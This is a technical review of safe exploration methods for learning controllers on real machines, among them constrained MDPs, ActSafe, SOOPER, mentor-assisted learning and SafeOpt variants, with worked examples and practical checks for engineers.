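Many newer methods describe safety by a cost instead of a set of states. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice: each action produces a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a budget d for each episode, where an episode is one trial from start to reset. The task is to

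maximize E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to g(π) = d − E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ 0

where π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything random in an episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a cost of 1 for every collision with an obstacle.

A limit on average cost can allow rare but severe accidents. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, and a policy has a 1% chance in each episode of an accident with a cost of 2,000. If its other episodes are harmless, its average cost is 20, so it satisfies the constraint even though the accident might destroy the robot. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has the same average but might cause nothing worse than scratches.

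Some versions also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts only 13% as much as the same collision at the start. This can be reasonable for operating costs, but breaking a robot's arm does as much damage late in the run as at the start.

Engineers can improve the constraint by ending the episode when the agent enters a failure state, assigning that event a cost of 1, and assigning no cost to anything else. The expected undiscounted cost is then the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.001 allows a 0.1% chance of failure per episode. Large and small costs can no longer offset each other, but the risk still builds up over many episodes.

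### Which limit suits irreversible damage

The same record can pass one kind of limit and fail another:

| Limit | Formula | Does the record with one cost of 2,000 pass? | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Yes | Energy use or minor wear |
| Cost of every episode | Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d each time | No | Heat that builds up and dissipates before the next run |
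| Every step | g(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every t | No, if the accident crossed the limit | Torque, speed or clearance |
| Probability of ever failing | P(any failure in the whole search) ≤ δ | No, a failure has occurred | Destroyed machines and injuries |

When damage is irreversible, the constraint should limit the probability of ever failing, because good episodes can't make up for a destroyed machine. Shrinking the risk per episode toward zero is not enough. Suppose the chance of a breakage in episode n is 1/(n + 1), given that the machine has survived so far. The risk falls from 50% in the first episode to 1% in the 99th, but the machine has only a 1% chance of surviving all 99. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore requires the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average.

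The practical way to enforce this is to set a limit on every step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) added a safety layer that corrects the agent's action in each state, using a linear model learned from past data to predict the action's effect. How well the layer protects the agent depends on what it checks. If it checked only the delivery robot's clearance, it would let the robot coast from 4.3 to 3.9 metres, after which no correction could prevent the crash. According to As and colleagues, filters of this kind can also lead to poor exploration, because they block unsafe actions but don't direct the agent toward useful data.

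### Exploring with a pessimistic model

ActSafe does choose its exploration for the data it will provide. SafeOpt's approach of predicting the safety of a whole setting is impractical for a neural network, so ActSafe instead learns how the machine moves from one state to the next, and keeps a set of models that fit the data. It treats a policy as safe if the policy's expected cost is within the budget under even the worst of these models:

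max over plausible models m of E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) | π, m] ≤ d

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and runs safe policies that pass through states where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, the agent looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

ActSafe's theorem is similar to SafeOpt's. It requires an initial safe policy, smooth dynamics and confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the chosen policy then stays within the budget in every training episode. Because the guarantee limits an average, the actual cost of an individual episode may still exceed the budget. The bound on the number of episodes also grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

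In their first test of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average prediction, without the pessimism, did incur safety costs, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. After exploration, both alternatives reached higher rewards than ActSafe.

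For simulated robots that navigate by camera, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. New networks cannot yet predict danger, so training began with 200,000 steps in which violations had no penalty. ActSafe then violated the constraints far less than the other methods, in ten repetitions per task, although one of those methods earned slightly more reward. In separate tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

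The initial phase made up less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot that makes 20 decisions per second, it would take almost three hours. The algorithm offers no protection during that time, so someone would have to supply a padded room, a weaker motor or existing recordings.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) replace this unprotected phase with a policy that is already safe. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. This policy may perform poorly, as long as it meets the cost limit. Like GoSafe, SOOPER lets a new controller act until a known one has to take over, but in SOOPER both can be neural networks.

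At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and the conservative policy does the rest. It allows the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

where Q is the pessimistic estimate. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and there is no discounting. If Q is 12 for the proposed action, the total is 22 and the agent may proceed. If Q is 17, the total is 27 and the conservative policy takes over. For the delivery robot at 4.3 metres, a good estimate would include the cost of the crash that follows one more step of coasting, so the takeover would happen in time.

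The estimate Q includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. In the theorem, the penalty's weight contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, so even slight uncertainty can trigger a takeover. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions from several neural networks, and its safety depends on whether that spread is realistic.

Between real episodes, SOOPER's agent practises in its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions harmlessly. A simulated run ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid a takeover only when it can earn more by itself. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER has no separate phase that ignores the reward, and its theorem also bounds the performance lost during training.

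In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained the conservative policies with the wrong dynamics and then continued training with the right ones. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. By default, they measured the cost as an average over 128 runs. If one run had a cost of 3,000 and the other 127 had a cost of zero, the average would be 23.4, which is within a limit of 25. Staying within the limit on average therefore does not rule out individual runs far above it.

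The agent also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in its motors and position measurements. The conservative policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the agent roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the reported cost met the constraint throughout training.

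This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would give, because the delays and the simulator's errors were real. But the limit applied to accumulated cost, so meeting it does not by itself show that the car never touched a tyre. Five training runs are also too few to show that violations are rare. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both guarantees for particular states and learning without resets, which matter when an agent could break the machine.

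### Asking for help before an irreparable mistake

An agent with no safe policy, simulator or earlier data faces a problem that no algorithm can solve alone. Suppose it has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can learn which is which only by trying one, and then it's too late to change. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A mentor who knows the right action can solve the problem by demonstrating it.

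The agent still has to decide when to ask. The theory assumes that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state, a property called local generalization. If μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

If L = 0.05 and two states are 0.1 apart, using the advice from one state in the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005.

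At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has recommended that action in a state within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve the algorithm's proposals.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if an agent has only local generalization to rely on, then in the worst case it must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They also proved that if local generalization holds and the mentor's policy comes from a known and sufficiently simple class, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the planned number of steps grows, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The 2025 paper shows that the agent's average reward also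 approaches the mentor's, without resets. If the mentor has a 5% chance of breaking the machine, these results do not make the agent safer than that.

The help is expensive. For T steps and a state described by n numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require:

| Numbers that describe the state | Questions | Share of steps | Mentor's time at 5 seconds per question |
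|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 44 hours |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 139 hours |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 741 hours |

With ten numbers, reducing the share to 10% would take 10²² steps. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent that mostly stays in familiar states might ask the mentor for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could also considerably reduce the number of requests, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole range of states.

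The theory also sets no limit on how long the mentor can take to answer. The delivery robot has a tenth of a second between decisions, so it would have to slow down before entering unfamiliar territory, or stop and wait. A quadrotor would need to hover safely while it waits, which it may not have learned to do yet.

Recognizing unfamiliar states may be an even harder requirement. The proof assumes the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, and that this distance reflects danger. Two camera images of a laboratory bench can be almost identical even though the beaker holds water in one and acid in the other. An agent that compares only the images would apply its advice about water to the acid without asking. Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

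## Checking whether a safety guarantee holds on the real machine

SafeOpt's theorem limits the chance of any violation during a search to δ, but only if its assumptions are true of the machine. Suppose δ is 5% and an engineer is 90% sure of the assumptions. The probability of a search without violations is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Reducing δ to 0.1% would raise this lower bound to about 90%, whereas becoming 99% sure of the assumptions, with δ still at 5%, would raise it to about 94%.

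Even with a safe starting point and a safety function that captures the hazard, the confidence bounds depend on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The kernel suits the function | The margin drops suddenly when a joint starts to vibrate, but the kernel expects gradual change |
| The function's norm, which measures its complexity, is at most B | Engineers guess 2.5, and the true norm is 10 |
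| The noise is as assumed | A sensor occasionally sends a false reading, or the noise grows with speed |
| The machine does not change | A worn gearbox has more friction in trial 40 than in trial 1 |

The first two are linked, because the same function can have a small norm under one kernel and a huge one under another. According to *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), researchers typically just assume that their Gaussian process prior, including the kernel, is correct.

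### How a long length scale hides danger

Many kernels have a length scale ℓ, which sets how far apart two settings can be and still have similar values. In the squared exponential kernel, the correlation between the values at two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

In this illustrative example, a robot arm has a speed dial, and g is its torque margin in newton-metres. Before any trials, the model predicts a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 10 at every setting. One noise-free trial at setting 4 then leaves a margin of 10. The true margin falls in a straight line from there, passes zero at about 4.83 and is −2 at setting 5. With β = 2, the model's view of setting 5 depends on ℓ:

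| Length scale | Predicted margin at 5 | Lower bound at 5 | Predicted chance of a violation | Highest setting approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 ± 8.0 | −9.8 | 22% | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8.8 ± 4.7 | −0.6 | 3% | 4.94 |
| 4 | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.004% | 5.89 |

With ℓ = 4, the model approves setting 5 by an apparently comfortable margin. With ℓ = 2, it still approves a few unsafe settings just above 4.83. Increasing β is a poor fix, because with ℓ = 4 and β = 3 the lower bound at setting 5 is still 2.3, and the model rejects the setting only when β reaches about 3.9.

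Engineers often automatically fit the length scale to the trials so far. This is risky early in a search, when the trials are close together and have nearly equal margins, because a long length scale fits such data well. Menn and colleagues attribute safety violations in two 2021 studies to such fitting.

### How often a constant β failed

The theoretical formulas for β require B and often give very wide intervals, so researchers have set β to a constant instead. The constant was 2 in the first quadrotor study, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in GoSafeOpt. In 2024, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues said they knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a valid formula.

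*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports tests of β = 2 on 100 computer-generated functions with a norm of 10. Each function had 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, and the Gaussian process had the correct kernel and noise level. A data set counted as a failure if the true function left the confidence interval anywhere. On average, 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets failed. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between them.

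Not every such failure is dangerous, because the true function may be above the interval, or the search may never visit the place where the interval is wrong. The researchers therefore also ran 10,000 complete searches on each of 100 functions. In the table, a final performance of 0% is a score exactly at the safety threshold, and 100% is the best possible score.

| Method | Searches with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Searches that never got started | Final performance |
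|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Corrected version, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Corrected version, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Corrected version, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The corrected version, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from B, the noise level and the locations of the trials so far. With the true norm, it had no violations in a million searches, although δ was 1%. But this formula always makes β larger than B, so here β was more than five times the usual constant. This made the intervals so wide that almost a third of the searches never started.

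The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.86%, below the 1% limit, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times the limit.

The corrected version is therefore only as reliable as the B value it uses. Fiedler and colleagues argue that, except in trivial cases, nobody can currently derive this value from realistic engineering knowledge. Engineers can't find it by trial and error either, because the first trials already have to be safe. If they choose a very high value, the search may never leave its starting point.

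A valid formula also doesn't protect against a wrong length scale. In another test, Real-β-SafeOpt had the true norm but a length scale four times too long. The reported figures are violations in 12.57% of all searches and in 9.43% of those on the worst function. These are inconsistent, since the average across functions can't exceed the rate on the worst one, but both are far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance.

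### Relying on slope and noise limits instead

The Lipschitz-only method approves settings using only a noise limit and the Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope of g. It uses the confidence intervals only to choose among approved settings, so engineers can adjust β or the length scale during a search without affecting safety.

This freedom also explains why the method performed well. The tests used β = 2, which makes the search aggressive, but at worst a wrong interval could cause an uninformative trial.

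The zero violations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10%. With that constant, the method's proof already guaranteed safety. The tests don't show how well an engineer could estimate the constant for a real machine. There is also no proof that the method explores everything it could safely reach, although Fiedler and colleagues saw no case where it failed to explore properly.

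They also doubled the noise limit to avoid false alarms. Suppose the true margin at a setting is 0.005 and readings can be off by 0.01. The setting is safe, but it could give a reading of −0.005, which looks like a violation and could trigger a costly emergency stop. With the doubled limit, the method approves only settings where this cannot happen.

The 2025 follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, takes all its results from the 2024 paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It concludes that SafeOpt-type methods cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on B. Control engineers already work with slope limits and noise limits, so they can better judge whether those assumptions are realistic.

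### Evidence from real machines

Menn and colleagues tested the Lipschitz-only approach on an Opel estate car that steered itself around a closed track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour. Each trial was one lap, and the car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On the longest straight, the software also injected a false 1-metre position error, and the car's rotation afterwards had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. This second test was needed because some controllers followed the path closely in the turns but oscillated on the straight.

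The first search tuned one parameter over 15 laps, and its best setting scored 70% better than the starting one. The second tuned three parameters over 13 laps and improved on its starting point by about 28%. Neither search violated a limit.

During these tests, the algorithm received some false measurements because of a flaw in the communication protocol. Menn and colleagues consider the method robust because the car stayed safe anyway. But the proof covers only errors within the noise limit. If a false reading overstated a margin by more than that limit, the guarantee no longer applied, and the car stayed safe for some other reason.

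There is also evidence from hardware that safety guarantees can fail. In a 2019 autonomous racing study, Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann tuned a single parameter on a race car. Stenger and colleagues blame the study's safety violations on wrong model parameters, while Menn and colleagues mention the same violations without giving a cause.

Other searches with a constant β, including the first quadrotor search and GoSafeOpt's three searches on a robot arm, had no recorded violations. Menn and colleagues also ran a SafeOpt method in simulation, 100 times each with one, two and three parameters, and no search violated a limit.

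### Is cautious behaviour enough?

Practitioners can reply that these methods behave cautiously even without a valid guarantee, and that caution is what matters in the laboratory. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms do behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure that hard safety constraints are met.

The paper's own figures support the reply for a typical function, since about 96% of searches with β = 2 had no violation. The test was also demanding, because a norm of 10 calls for a much larger β. A machine with a simpler response might cause fewer failures, and the paper doesn't report results for β = 3 or 4.

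Engineers don't know which kind of function their machine has. On the worst function, 28.62% of searches had a violation, but a laboratory would still have a 26% chance of completing four searches in a row without one, and might then conclude that its settings were safe.

A wrong length scale weakens the reply further, because the search may not be cautious at all. In the speed-dial example with ℓ = 4, it could jump from setting 4 straight to an unsafe one. A constant β is therefore reasonable when the laboratory can tolerate an occasional failure, or when a tested interlock turns violations into recoverable crashes, but it is not sufficient evidence of safety when a violation could injure someone.

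### Newer methods and what they require

Since late 2025, researchers have proposed ways to replace the remaining assumptions. The usual theorems assume that large measurement errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, and that the same limit applies at every setting. Radar and lidar measurements can violate the first assumption, and many machines produce more noise at some settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only a noise model from which a computer can draw random errors.

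For each trial, the algorithm draws many errors and uses the largest as a noise limit. The number of draws depends on how often the real error may exceed this limit and how confident the engineers want to be. With one measured quantity, a 10% allowed chance of exceeding the limit and an overall confidence of 99.9%, the first trial requires 71 draws and the twentieth requires 128. The algorithm then calculates β from these limits.

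In a simulated test with large errors that varied with the setting, the standard method made unsafe trials and the new one did not. The comparison was lopsided, though, because Tokmak and colleagues gave the standard method a noise level of 0.00001, while the typical error in the middle of the search range was about 0.1. The test shows that assuming too little noise is dangerous, but not how the standard method would have performed with a realistic noise level.

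The new method still needs a value for B. The researchers used 1 for the test functions, whose norm they knew because they had constructed them. They also used 1 for a simulated Panda arm, where the true norm was unknown. The simulated arm had no violations in 200 trials.

In 2026, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues removed B as well, in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. Engineers describe the unknown function as a sum of chosen shapes with random weights. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

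1. Draw many complete functions from this description.
2. Adjust each function to match the trials so far, allowing for noise.
3. At every setting, use the lowest and highest drawn values as the bounds.
4. Approve a setting if the lowest value of every safety function is at or above its threshold.

If five functions have margins of 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 at a setting, the lower bound is the smallest of these, 2, and the algorithm approves the setting. A sixth function with a margin of −1 would rule it out. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard formula required 21,338 functions. A newer calculation needed only 674, because 28 of them determined the bounds. The functions can include sudden jumps, which an ordinary Gaussian process represents poorly.

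The researchers tuned two gains on a real Furuta pendulum, with limits of 90 degrees on the arm's angle and 45 degrees on the pendulum's. In 20 trials the algorithm violated neither limit, and the best controller made the pendulum oscillate much less. But the guarantee was only that each trial had at least a 90% chance of being safe. If every trial carried the full 10% risk, the chance of completing 20 without a violation would be 12%. A stricter setting is possible but requires drawing more functions.

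This method also requires the real function to resemble the drawn ones. For the pendulum, the researchers assumed a cautious length scale of 1% of each gain's range. A wrong choice would cause the same problem as in the speed-dial example. If the computer drew 674 functions from that example's Gaussian process with ℓ = 4, the chance that any of them was below zero at setting 5 would be only about 3%. Tokmak and colleagues leave robustness to a wrong model for future work.

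| Method | What it replaces | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | A constant β | A valid B, the right kernel and a noise level |
| Lipschitz-only method | B and the kernel, for safety purposes | A slope limit and a maximum noise |
| Scenario-based noise limits | Normal-like noise with one limit for all settings | A realistic noise model, a valid B and the right kernel |
| Function-based bounds | B and the slope limit | A realistic model of the whole function and of the noise |

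For most machines, the slope and noise limits are the easiest of these to check, because both have physical units and an engineer can compare them with measurements.

### Before the first trial

Engineers should first run the whole search in simulation, with the kernel, β, thresholds and starting point they plan to use on the machine. They should repeat it many times, varying friction, payload, noise and delays. Even if a hundred simulated searches produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 3%, and that figure applies only to machines that behave like the simulator.

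The next step is a sensitivity test, in which engineers can halve the assumed length scale, double the assumed noise and double the slope limit, then check which settings the algorithm would still classify as safe. In the speed-dial example, setting 5 passes with ℓ = 4 but fails with ℓ = 2, so its classification depends on a guess about the length scale. The first trials should use only settings that pass under every plausible assumption.

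The test car shows how much the slope limit matters. Menn and colleagues scaled each parameter to a range from 0 to 1 and used a slope limit for path deviation of 4 metres when tuning one parameter and 10 metres when tuning three. If a lap leaves a margin of 1.5 metres and the maximum noise is 0.1 metres, the deviation limit allows the next setting to be up to 0.35 away in the first case and 0.14 in the second. For rotation, they used a slope limit of 3 in simulation but 1.5 on the car, relying on expert knowledge and lessons from the simulations. Halving the limit doubles the permitted step, so engineers should record the evidence for such a choice.

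Repeated runs of a known safe setting give a first estimate of the noise. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is larger than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). After 20 runs, that chance is about 5%, so the largest error so far is too low to use as an upper bound on the noise. Noise may also be greater near the safety limit than at the starting point, which is a reason to add a generous margin.

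Finally, engineers should test the interlocks and the connection between the sensors and the algorithm. Menn and colleagues recovered the correct values from the car's log only after the experiment. A program that compared each received value with the log could have caught the false readings before the next trial.

### During the search

Before each trial, the algorithm should save its prediction for every safety function. Afterwards, engineers can calculate how surprising the measurement y was:

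z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model is right, z is between −2 and 2 in about 95% of trials. Three or more values outside that range in ten trials would happen less than 1% of the time. Surprisingly high margins count too, because they also show that the model is wrong.

This check works best with small steps. In the speed-dial example with ℓ = 4, suppose the engineers try 4.5 before 5. The model predicts a margin of 9.9 with a standard deviation of 1.2, but the measured margin is 4, so z is −4.8. The trial is safe and reveals the error before the arm reaches an unsafe setting. With the more suitable ℓ = 1, z would be only −1.0.

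To detect drift, engineers can repeat the starting setting at regular intervals, for example in every tenth trial. Suppose its margin is 10.0 newton-metres in trial 1, then 9.1, 8.0 and 7.1 in trials 11, 21 and 31. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the drop of 2.9 is about four times the typical difference between two readings due to noise alone. The machine is losing roughly 0.1 newton-metres of margin per trial, so a setting that had a margin of 2 in trial 5 may be unsafe by trial 31.

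A standard Gaussian process does not account for when each trial happened, so it mixes old and new readings. Engineers could subtract 2.9 from the oldest margins and smaller amounts from later ones, but this assumes that every setting has lost the same amount, and wear may reduce the margin more at high torque. Discarding the old data and expanding again from the starting setting is safer, provided that setting still has enough margin.

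Someone should also watch the results as they arrive. In the car tests, a co-pilot could inspect plots of the model in real time. The car did not stop between laps, so the algorithm had to choose the next setting before the current lap finished. It used only completed laps to decide which settings were safe, and any search that chooses its next trial before the current one ends needs the same rule.

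### When to stop

Engineers should write the stopping rules before the search begins, because it is tempting to explain away a warning when the scores are improving. When no violation is acceptable, they should stop the search and return to the machine's usual controller if:

- a measured safety function falls below zero, even at a starting setting
- a measurement is below the predicted lower bound by more than the noise can explain
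- a repeat of a known setting differs from earlier runs by more than the noise can explain
- an interlock or an operator ends a run, unless the plan includes a budget for such stops
- the algorithm's data are missing or disagree with the machine's log
- someone replaces a part, changes the payload or alters the machine in another way

Raising β and carrying on after a stop may not address the cause. In the speed-dial example, the model still approved an unsafe setting at β = 3. The engineers first need to find which assumption failed, correct it and repeat the simulations with the new values. If they can't find the cause, they should treat every setting the model approved as unproven and run only those with separate evidence of safety.
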